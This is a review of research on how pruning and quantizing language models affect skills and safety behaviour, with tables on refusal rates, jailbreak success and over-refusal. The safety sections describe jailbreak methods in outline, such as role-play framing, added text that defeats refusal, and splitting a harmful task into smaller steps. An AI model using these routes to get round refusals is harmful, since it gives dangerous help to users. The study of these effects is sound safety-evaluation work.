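In *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, Wee, Park and Lee (2025) removed a set of layers from Llama-3.1-8B, then tried the same set with layer 29 in place of layer 30. The change lowered accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions from 62.2% to 38.0%, while two other tests showed little change or a slight gain. This seems to show that a layer can matter for only some tasks, but about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so the model may simply have switched from nearly always answering "yes" to nearly always answering "no".

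*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from experiments that removed one layer at a time from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Losing certain layers sharply lowered scores in maths and coding but left news summaries mostly intact. The critical layers differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a layer near the middle also lowered accuracy on questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the researchers checked only the first token of the answer. The damage therefore affected calculation as well as the writing of long solutions. One pruned model set out a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

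The best layers to remove also depend on how the model is repaired afterwards. Some methods replace the missing layers with a simple linear map, which needs no training. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 pruned models and found that this repair changed the best choice from scattered layers to consecutive ones. Methods that ignored the repair when choosing layers missed the best repaired result by up to 189%.

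### Four small models and six skills

Dhoka and colleagues measured the damage to a wider range of skills after using block influence to prune four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The six skills were instruction following, school maths problems, knowledge (measured on MMLU), the handling of safe and unsafe requests, structured output (producing data in a required format) and function calling (writing a correct request to another program).

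Here is the share of the original score that each model kept before any recovery training, with figures corrected for guessing in brackets:

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Maths | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Instruction following | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |
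| Knowledge | 76% (−5%) | 57% (24%) | 87% (68%) | 72% (9%) |
| Safety | 75% (39%) | 80% (37%) | 77% (29%) | 85% (64%) |

The correction matters because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a test with four options. It subtracts the chance score from both results:

corrected retention = (pruned score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Llama's knowledge score fell from about 32%, which was already low, to just under 25%, which is no better than guessing. The model therefore lost all the knowledge this test had detected, even though its score dropped by only about a quarter.

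Function calling and maths collapsed in all four models. The order in which the other skills broke down was less consistent across models after the scores were corrected. Agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Much of the collapse in function calling came from badly formatted calls. After pruning, a program could parse only 6% of Llama's calls and none of Qwen's. One missing bracket can make a call unreadable, whereas a multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers.

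Dhoka and colleagues chose how much to prune to make the damage measurable, so the table can't show which model withstands pruning best. Lighter pruning did less harm to Llama. After losing one layer, it kept 35% of its maths score and at least 75% of every other score. Qwen's function-calling and maths scores were already near zero after it lost four of its 28 layers.

### Refusals before and after recovery training

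The safety test had 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones that sound risky. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which matched a human reader's judgement on 92% of a sample. They did not check whether the other replies were harmful, so some of the drop may come from nonsensical replies rather than harmful ones.

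Each safety score in the table is the average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. A model that refuses nothing therefore scores 50%, and two very different models can have the same score. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe requests but also 51% of harmless ones, for a score of 73%.

Recovery training used prompts for each skill and answers written by the original model. After training on a million tokens spread evenly over the skills, the model reproduced Qwen's over-refusal, refusing 59% of harmless requests. With 4.48 million tokens, it refused 52%. A different mixture, which contained no safety examples, produced a model that refused only 6% of harmless requests but also only 50% of unsafe ones, about half as many as the original refused. Its safety score was still 99% of the original's.

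The same trade-off appeared in SmolLM2. With the even mixture, it refused 75% of unsafe requests and 21% of harmless ones. With another mixture, it refused 43% and 8%. Which version is better depends on how the model will be used, but a single safety score would not show the trade-off.

Other skills recovered unevenly. After a million tokens of the even mixture, the models had regained 54% to 97% of their original function-calling scores but only 15% to 38% of their maths scores. Training on 4.48 million tokens raised the maths range to 29% to 58%, though SmolLM2's function calling fell from 93% to 77%. These figures may overstate recovery, because the training prompts closely resembled the tests.

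In Llama, training only the last three layers worked about as well as adding LoRA corrections throughout the model, but in the other three models it worked worse. Dhoka and colleagues also used 21 short trial runs to look for the best mixture of training examples. Training on the even mixture with the same total number of tokens gave results that were as good or better, because maths performance recovered too slowly for short trials to predict its progress.

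### Larger models and longer recovery

These were small models with a small recovery budget, so larger models might lose less or recover more. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models of up to eight billion parameters, then trained the pruned models on answers from the originals. Llama-3.1-8B regained nearly 90% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tests where it had to write out an answer.

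They then retrained all the pruned models' weights on problems like those in GSM8K, a school maths test. Llama's accuracy on the test rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original model's 79.3%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2% (originally 89.4%), and Mistral 7B reached only 11.3% (originally 46.1%).

Even much longer recovery training may not be enough. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a published model made by removing half the original's layers and then training it by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. But the model's developers reported better results after additional training on maths, code and instructions, so this low score does not prove that the loss was permanent.

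Long reasoning is especially fragile because errors accumulate. If pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of completing five steps without an error falls from 99.5% to 95%, while the chance of completing 300 steps without an error falls from 74% to 5%.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, MMLU accuracy declined slowly, but accuracy on AIME competition maths was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Allowing more tokens for reasoning no longer helped much once two or three layers had been removed. Pruned models often got stuck in loops, rechecking the same case or repeating the same statement. Retraining on 10,000 worked solutions improved the scores but did not restore the benefit of longer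 reasoning.

### Removing attention heads

Removing attention often seems to do less damage than removing the feed-forward part. When Men and colleagues removed only the attention from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 7.65, whereas removing only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. *ElastiFormer* (2024) similarly found that randomly removing feed-forward parts from Gemma 2 2B did more damage than randomly removing attention heads.

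But attention matters a great deal when an answer depends on particular earlier tokens. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), some models performed surprisingly well without attention in their upper layers on three kinds of task, including summarising news, but every model fell to the level of guessing on arithmetic. Finding a fact in a long text can depend on a few heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) reports that removing 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, made it fail almost completely at this task. Removing a different set of 32, which an older method had identified as important for retrieval, did much less damage.

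Removing attention layers can do more harm than removing feed-forward layers, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examines a version of Mistral that turns text into vectors for search. With 16 attention layers removed, its search scores were close to zero on several tests, but with 16 feed-forward layers removed it remained moderately effective.

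Removing heads can also reduce unwanted behaviour, such as reciting memorised text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, gave GPT-2 XL the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised and counted how often it reproduced the next 32 exactly. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads cut the count from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. They chose which heads to remove using other Wikipedia text, so perplexity may not improve on other kinds of text. Removing the same number of heads at random cut the count further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 147.

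A single changed token breaks an exact match over 32 tokens. If each token had an independent 7% chance of changing, about nine in ten memorised passages would no longer match. The pruned model may therefore still reveal much of a passage's content when the match fails.

### Removing feed-forward channels

In Llama models, the feed-forward part multiplies its input x by two matrices, combines the results and multiplies by a third:

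output = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

SiLU is a smooth function that pushes negative values towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each channel uses one column of W_up, the matching column of W_gate and one row of W_down. These weights are coupled, so an engineer has to remove them together.

Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, scored each channel by the range of its incoming weights, from lowest to highest, added over W_up and W_gate. The experiments removed the channels with the narrowest ranges from Llama-3.2 models, without recovery training. These were base models, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions:

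| Test | 1B, 40% of channels removed | 3B, 10% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 31.1% → 26.9% | 56.1% → 43.3% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 6.6% → 2.1% | 26.8% → 14.2% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 10.4% → 15.2% | 9.4% → 13.1% |
| Multi-step reasoning (MUSR) | 34.0% → 42.9% | 36.4% → 37.3% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA-MC2) | 37.7% → 43.0% | 39.2% → 37.7% |

Martra suggests that channels with a narrow range of weights mainly store facts, while those with a wide range help the model follow instructions. Pruning may also remove accidental patterns that interfere with following instructions.

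A simpler explanation for the gain is that a damaged model can pass some of these tests by accident. IFEval checks mechanical requirements, and some of them, such as avoiding commas, need no understanding. Removing 60% of the 1B model's channels raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.6 to 323, so the model could barely predict ordinary prose. It still scored 13.7% on IFEval, above the original's 10.4%.

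Results from the instruction-tuned 1B model support this doubt. Its IFEval score fell from 36.4% to 14.6% with 40% of the channels removed. With 60% removed, it fell to 13.7%, the same as the base model. Martra concludes that pruning erased what instruction tuning had added and left the base model's ability intact. But any badly damaged version of this model might score roughly 13.7%.

The truthfulness result has a similar problem. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods, and its MC2 score is the share of probability a model gives to true answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a popular falsehood, 0.1 to another false answer and 0.15 to each of two true answers, so it scores 0.30. If pruning makes the probabilities more even, they might become 0.34, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.22. The score would rise to 0.44, even though the model still gives the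 popular falsehood the highest probability.

Martra accepts this explanation for most of the rise. Removing 60% of channels raised the 1B model's MC2 score from 37.7% to 46.6%, but raised its score for choosing the single correct answer only from 23.4% to 23.8%.

### How much depends on the type of unit?

At first sight, removing layers destroys instruction following and removing channels improves it. But Dhoka and colleagues tested chat models, while most of Martra's results come from base models. Both also tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and there the losses look much alike:

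| Share of the original score kept | 2 of 16 layers removed | 40% of channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 43% | 40% |
| Maths | 7% | 5% |
| Knowledge, corrected for guessing | −5% | 5% |

The two experiments used different prompts, so the close match is partly luck. Judging by the model's dimensions, the removed layers contained about 10% of its weights and the removed channels about 26%, which suggests that removing layers did more damage per weight removed. However, the model lost similar types of skill in both cases.

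Methods that remove the same type of unit can also have very different effects. Men and colleagues compared four ways of removing about 27% of Llama 2 7B without recovery training, drawing partly on earlier published results:

| Method | What it removes or merges | MMLU | Summary score (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 45.4% | 19.4 |
| ShortGPT | Layers with low block influence | 44.0% | 0.7 |
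| LaCo | Merges similar layers | 26.5% | 15.6 |
| LLM-Pruner | Groups of coupled weights, by Taylor score | 23.3% | 11.5 |
| SliceGPT | Rows and columns of the matrices | 28.9% | 4.9 |

ShortGPT and LaCo both reduce the number of layers. ShortGPT kept almost all of the MMLU score but ruined the summaries, while LaCo lost much of the MMLU score but kept most of the summary quality. The results also varied by model. On Llama 2 13B, ShortGPT lowered the summary score only from 23.5 to 17.6.

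The rule for choosing channels matters just as much. Martra tried three other rules based on weights alone, including the common rule of removing the channels with the smallest weights. Removing only 10% of the 1B model's channels by these rules raised perplexity from 5.4 to between 407 and 1,523 on a test of predicting a passage's last word. Removing channels with a narrow range raised it to 17.9. Martra did not test the Taylor criterion, which chooses channels using gradients and might produce a different pattern of losses.

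### Do pruned models hallucinate less?

An early study suggested that pruning could make summaries more reliable. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed half the individual weights from five chat models, either without a fixed pattern or in a 2:4 pattern. They used software to estimate how much of each summary the original document did not support. The estimated risk of hallucination was significantly lower after pruning in 284 of 300 comparisons.

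People who read 100 pairs of summaries without knowing their source gave a more mixed verdict:

| Which summary had more of the problem? | Original Llama 2 7B | Pruned Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | 31 | 14 |
| Missing important information | 5 | 18 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 |

For Mistral 7B, the difference in unsupported content was only 12 to 10. For both models, readers also found the original's summaries closer in meaning to the document more often than the pruned version's.

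Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest pruning removes stored knowledge, so the model copies more from the document. Copying makes unsupported statements less likely, and the pruned models whose wording overlapped most with the document generally had the lowest estimated risk of making them. But for the Llama 2 models, overlap fell until 30% of the weights were gone and rose only with heavier pruning, while the estimated risk fell throughout. Increased copying therefore can't explain the improvement from light pruning.

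*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for removing whole units. It tested three structured methods on Llama-3.1-8B, each removing an eighth of the targeted components. The model's score for summarising government reports fell from 0.302 to between 0.098 and 0.237. The score measures overlap with a reference summary, not hallucination, and it can fall because a summary leaves things out.

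*ART* (2026) describes more direct evidence that a model hallucinates when the heads that retrieve information from a text are removed, while removing other heads leaves retrieval intact. If summaries improve because a model relies more on the document, removing its retrieval heads should make them worse. None of these later experiments repeated the 2023 comparison after removing whole layers, heads or channels, so its result may not hold for structured pruning.

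## Does a language model that keeps its test scores also keep its safety training?

A compressed model can keep most of its scores on knowledge tests and still refuse far fewer harmful requests. But many compressed models refuse about as often as the originals, and some refuse more. Rounding weights to 8 bits rarely changes the overall refusal rate much. Results for 4-bit rounding and pruning vary with the model, the compression method and the way researchers measure safety.

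### Counting refusals

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline requests for dangerous help. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Researchers test for over-refusal by sending harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around safety training, for instance by presenting a request as part of a role-playing story, and the attack success rate is the share of such prompts that work. Toxicity tests score the model's text for insults and hatred.

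The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for set phrases. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine terms, including "sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "dangerous". This rule would count a fraudulent email containing "we are sorry for the delay" as a refusal and would miss "I won't help with that".

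A second language model can read the whole reply and act as a judge, but it makes mistakes too. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared a judge with human labels in a test that supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, while the rate estimated from the human labels was 38.3%. Much of the disagreement was over replies cut off at 128 tokens. Many of these opened like a refusal and had only begun to comply, which was enough for a human to label them harmful, but the judge often did not.

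Altered spelling and punctuation cause other classification errors. In work by von Rad and colleagues, one classifier matched human labels on only 8 of 13 replies to jailbreak prompts. It labelled a refusal as harmful because digits replaced many of the letters, and it labelled some harmful replies without punctuation as safe.

The label on a single prompt can be unstable even with a perfect judge. In Kaya's test, rounding to 8 bits changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts for three small models, but it changed the overall rate of harmful replies by at most 1.2 percentage points. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, also makes labels less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. A few examples of lost refusals are therefore weak evidence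 of whether compression has made a model less safe overall.

### The first broad comparisons

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 13 billion parameters on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The study compressed them with two quantization methods and with three pruning methods that all used the 2:4 pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, no 8-bit copy lost more than 3 points on any aspect, and 4-bit copies of Llama 2 13B Chat lost less than 5.

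Pruning did much more damage. It lowered Llama 2 13B Chat's scores by 13 to 19 points on the MMLU knowledge test and 10 to 32 points on toxicity, so an ordinary test would have shown that something was wrong. MMLU was a worse guide to the safety of a 3-bit copy produced by the quantizer GPTQ, which lost only about 8 points on MMLU but about 50 on toxicity. This copy answered 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, whereas less compressed copies answered between 10% and 60%. Its instructions prohibited toxic content, and Hong and colleagues suspect that it had lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

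They count any reply outside the expected set of answers as a refusal, and their privacy test treats refusals as safe. A model that produces nonsense can therefore appear safe on that test.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, found the same problem in toxicity scores. They removed 10% to 60% of the weights from Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions, and also tested three quantization methods. When they removed the smallest weights, toxicity eventually fell close to zero, but by then the output was no longer readable English. Bias on multiple-choice questions, which don't require fluent writing, mostly stayed the same or increased.

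In the same study, Tülu 2 13B with 8-bit weights scored 55.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 32.3% for the 7B version with 16-bit weights, which takes up about as much memory. Removing half of the 13B model's weights with GBLM, instead of storing them in 8 bits, gave 44.4%. GBLM uses gradients, as the Taylor criterion does, but removes individual weights.

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reached the more hopeful conclusion that moderate pruning can make some chat models refuse more harmful requests. They combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates and sent the 2,250 prompts to three chat models, each with seven billion parameters. They used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers. Moderate pruning raised Llama 2 Chat's refusal rates by an average of 8.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.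 With 30% removed, the model refused less than the original. Vicuna improved less than Llama 2 Chat, and Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, did not improve.

Incoherent answers can't easily explain this gain, because Hasan and colleagues counted only refusals as safe and treated a failed attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak. Their judge matched human labels on all 59 validation examples, although a sample of that size could miss an error rate of several percent.

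Their other evidence is weaker. An automated attack using ten harmful requests succeeded on four against the original model and on none against the model with 30% of its attention weights removed. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for this difference, although they call it statistically significant. With 40% removed, the attack again succeeded on four. The original model already refused 5,699 of a separate set of 5,720 jailbreak prompts, which left almost no room for improvement.

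### Retained ability and retained safety in UniComp

These early studies tested older models and did not include distillation. UniComp covers all three kinds of compression. In its main comparison, von Rad and colleagues applied the following methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Type | Methods |
|---|---|
| Pruning of individual weights | Wanda and SparseGPT, each removing 50% either freely or in the 2:4 pattern |
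| Quantization | AWQ and GPTQ with 4-bit weights, SmoothQuant with 8-bit weights and activations |
| Pruning followed by distillation | Minitron-Depth and Minitron-Width for Llama, Low-Rank Clone for Qwen |

This gives 17 method–model pairs, with nine compressed versions of Llama and eight of Qwen. The clearest cases of structured pruning in the comparison are Minitron-Depth, which has half of the original's layers, and Minitron-Width, which has all of the layers but in narrower form.

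Each score is a percentage of the original model's result. Performance combines knowledge, reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following. Six other scores, based on 30 datasets, cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Von Rad and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between performance and each of the six across the 17 pairs. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with performance, with values between 0.73 and 0.90. The correlations for safety (−0.04), fairness (+0.36) and privacy (+0.33) were not significant.

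Some compressed models lost a larger share of their fairness or safety score than of their knowledge score. The 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama kept 99.8% of its knowledge score but only 67.5% of its fairness score. Minitron-Depth kept 92% of the original's knowledge score and 86% of its safety score, and Minitron-Width kept 95% and 84%.

With only 17 pairs, however, a result of −0.04 is consistent with a true correlation between about −0.5 and +0.45. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.49 to count as significant, so the study could have missed moderate links with fairness and privacy. The pairs also come from only two original models, and within each, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.2 between performance and safety.

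### One safety score, three behaviours

The safety score has a more serious problem, because it averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of openly harmful requests and correct handling of harmless requests that sound risky. A model that refuses less tends to get worse at the second and better at the third. Here are the three parts for some versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests handled well | Safety score |
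|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 87.0% | 57.0% | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 91.0% | 77.9% | 61.5% | 100.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 91.0% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 95.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 37.0% | 88.7% | 62.0% | 84.4 |
| Minitron-Width | 87.9% | 35.6% | 63.0% | 84.2 |
| Minitron-Depth | 87.9% | 36.0% | 66.5% | 86.4 |

The GPTQ copy and Minitron-Width have almost the same safety score, but they failed on different requests. The GPTQ copy still refused openly harmful requests but was vulnerable to jailbreaks, while Minitron-Width resisted jailbreaks but answered most openly harmful requests. Minitron-Depth's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 51 percentage points, yet its safety score of 86 suggests only a modest loss. Similar averaging hid changes in refusals in the small models that had whole layers removed.

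The jailbreak figures look doubtful. They come partly from the classifier that judged only 8 of 13 replies to jailbreaks correctly. Also, 13 of the 19 published jailbreak figures, counting those for both original models, match a figure for harmful requests to two decimal places. So many matches are hard to explain by chance, so some of the figures may be copying errors.

The near-zero correlation between safety and retained performance comes from the jailbreak and harmless-request parts of the safety score. When the 17 pairs are ranked only by how well they kept refusing openly harmful requests, the correlation with retained performance is about 0.83, so plain refusals declined along with ability in this comparison.

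A test of knowledge alone would still have missed the worst cases. The Minitron models lost about half of their reasoning and instruction-following scores and most of their refusals, but almost none of their knowledge. Von Rad and colleagues did not separate the effect of removing units from that of distillation. If the distillation text contained few refusals, the smaller models had little chance to relearn them.

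### Stable quality with fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) examines what developers would miss if, to save time, they tested a quantized model's safety only when its quality looked poor. The study compares 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models from four families, none larger than about seven billion parameters. The formats include seven levels of GGUF, which people often use to run models on their own computers, and 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ.

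Kadadekar calls a combination a hidden danger if quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusals fall by at least 10. Nine of the 51 met this definition, and seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. These are some of them:

| Model and format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
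| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Quality here means BERTScore, which measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference text. Rounding a small model's weights is unlikely to make it 8 points better at anything, so BERTScore may be a poor guide to ability as well as to safety. The size of the loss also depends on how one counts refusals. The largest change for any GPTQ copy was 68 points by the measure in the table but 51 points when a language model judged the replies. Both changes are large, and all nine cases remained when a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled a sample of the replies.

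No model's judged refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points in Q4_K_M, a GGUF format that also stores most weights in about 4 bits, so using 4 bits does not by itself cause the losses.

Another study from the same month found that AWQ did little harm. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, in 161 configurations overall. Six language models judged the roughly 322,000 replies. With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

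Temperature affected the consistency of decisions more than the average attack success rate. In vulnerable models, the share of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where that average changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal also found that the combined effect of quantization and a high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

These studies may conflict partly because Kadadekar counted refusals, while Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks. If a damaged model gives a muddled, useless answer to a harmful request, it has stopped refusing, but the attack has not succeeded, so only Kadadekar's measure would record a loss of safety. The studies also used different models, so we would need to test the same models on both measures to tell how much of the conflict this explains.

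### Refusals lost and gained

Counting only lost refusals can also make compression look worse than it is. Li and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to six chat models with one to eight billion parameters, then quantized the models or removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the individual weights. In their October 2026 article, they emphasise the refusals that disappeared, up to 14 of 100 requests, and conclude that compression systematically weakens safety.

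They also report the total number of changed decisions, so the number of new refusals follows by subtraction. With 20% of the weights removed, the results were:

| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

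Across both levels of pruning, total refusals rose in six cases, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Rounding Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits removed 5 refusals and added 16. Compression therefore changed which requests the models refused, but the figures don't show a general loss of refusals. Most of the net changes are too small to interpret, because the test used 100 prompts, cut replies off and relied on a list of phrases to detect refusals.

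The lost refusals could still matter. If a developer has confirmed that a model refuses a particular dangerous request, a new refusal of some other request doesn't make up for losing that refusal.

Kaya found a clearer increase in refusals. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy stopped complying on 54 prompts and started complying on 13. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious in general without getting better at recognising harm.

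### Failing to help is different from refusing

Safety is also harder to judge in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. A complicated jailbreak may require the model to work through several steps, and a model damaged by compression may agree to help but fail to complete them.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts in September 2026. GPT-4o rated the harm in each reply on a six-point scale, and its ratings correlated at above 0.9 with those of six human raters in a check on one model. The study covers 4-bit quantization, removal of 25% of the individual weights, and compression of the key-value cache, which leaves the weights alone but discards much of the stored information about earlier text. Here are some results for one set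 of jailbreaks, alongside accuracy on AIME competition maths:

| Model | Compression | Harm rating | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 2.92 | 46.7% |
| | Pruning (Wanda) | 2.88 | 33.3% |
| | Cache compression (SnapKV) | 0.78 | 20.0% |
| QwQ-32B | None | 3.46 | 66.7% |
| | Pruning (Wanda) | 3.60 | 70.0% |
| | Cache compression (SnapKV) | 2.36 | 36.7% |

Yang and colleagues separated refusals from failed attempts and found that cache compression made both models refuse less often and fail more often. The models seem much safer after compression because more of their attempts don't produce a useful answer. This is poor protection, because a user could break a task into smaller steps that the model can manage.

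Pruning hardly changed the harm ratings, even where it clearly lowered the maths score. It made QwQ-32B slightly more harmful and slightly better at maths. Whether compression appeared to make a model more or less harmful could also depend on the set of prompts. Quantising R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ raised its harm rating from 2.92 to 3.54 on one set and lowered it from 0.70 to 0.10 on the other.

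Yang and colleagues found that cache compression increased failed attempts by reasoning models and also by Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, whose rate rose from 10.5% to 26.4%. This suggests that failed attempts are not a special weakness of reasoning models, although the paper argues that they are.

### What separates the models that stayed safe?

The number of bits explains some of the pattern. Problems were small at 8 bits and often severe at 3 bits or fewer, but at 4 bits the format mattered more. Kaya found that Q4_K_M had no clear effect on either of two models whose refusals had shifted under another 4-bit format, and Kadadekar also found small changes with Q4_K_M. But Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks in Kaya's usual 4-bit format, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by over 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies. A result for one compressed copy of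 a model therefore may not apply to another.

Larger models may lose less of their safety behaviour when quantized. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ and GPTQ losses were more than 60 points for Llama-3.2-1B, about 20 for Llama-3.2-3B and less than 16 for Mistral 7B. But those models differ in more than size, and in Li and colleagues' tests the smaller Gemma-2 2B changed fewer of its decisions than Mistral 7B did.

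Strong safety training before compression also seems to help. SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest of Prasad and Pal's nine models, got much worse, and Hasan and colleagues saw the largest improvement in the model that had initially refused most. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of models, and a model that already complies with nearly every jailbreak can't get much worse.

Training after compression can matter more than any of these. After a long distillation, the Minitron models refused only about 36% of openly harmful requests, while Llama models with half their individual weights removed and no further training refused 60% to 80%. In the small models that lost whole layers, how much refusal behaviour returned also depended on the mix of examples in recovery training.

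The evidence on structured pruning is the most limited. Apart from the distilled models in UniComp, these comparisons removed only individual weights, either without a fixed pattern or in the 2:4 pattern. None pruned channels or attention heads with the Taylor criterion and then measured refusals before any retraining.

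## Why can refusal change more than ability does?

Researchers have not settled why compression can change refusal more than ability, but four explanations have some support. Scoring data usually contain few harmful requests, so compression does little to protect refusals. Refusal may depend on a small part of the network. The first few words of a reply largely decide whether it will be a refusal. Heavy compression can also damage a model so badly that it writes neither a refusal nor a useful answer. All four can be true at once, and compressed models seem to lose refusals for different reasons.

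### Scoring data without harmful requests

If a pruning method scores each unit's importance on ordinary text, a unit that the model uses mainly for refusing will look unimportant, like the channel that mattered on only one input in a hundred.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared two kinds of scoring data. They used Wanda to remove half the individual weights from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. One set of scoring data held ordinary instructions with safety-related ones filtered out, and the other held harmful requests with refusals. They then sent each model 100 different harmful requests, both plain and with extra text designed to defeat refusal. These are the shares that the models failed to refuse:

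| Scoring data | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, extra text | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Harmful requests and refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |

When the models were attacked, using harmful requests in the scoring data prevented most of the loss. Compared with using ordinary instructions, this lowered average accuracy on five ordinary tests by about 1.7 points for Llama 2 and 0.3 points for Llama 3. However, the harmful requests in the scoring data and in the test came from the same collection, so the benefit might be smaller for less familiar requests.

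The lack of harmful requests in the scoring data can't be the whole explanation. Removing Llama 2's smallest weights requires no scoring data, yet it did far more damage, and the model failed to refuse 60% of plain requests. The evidence from quantization is also mixed. Kadadekar found the largest losses in copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, which both use scoring data. But the default 4-bit method in Kaya's tests uses none, and it still changed how two of three models handled harmful requests.

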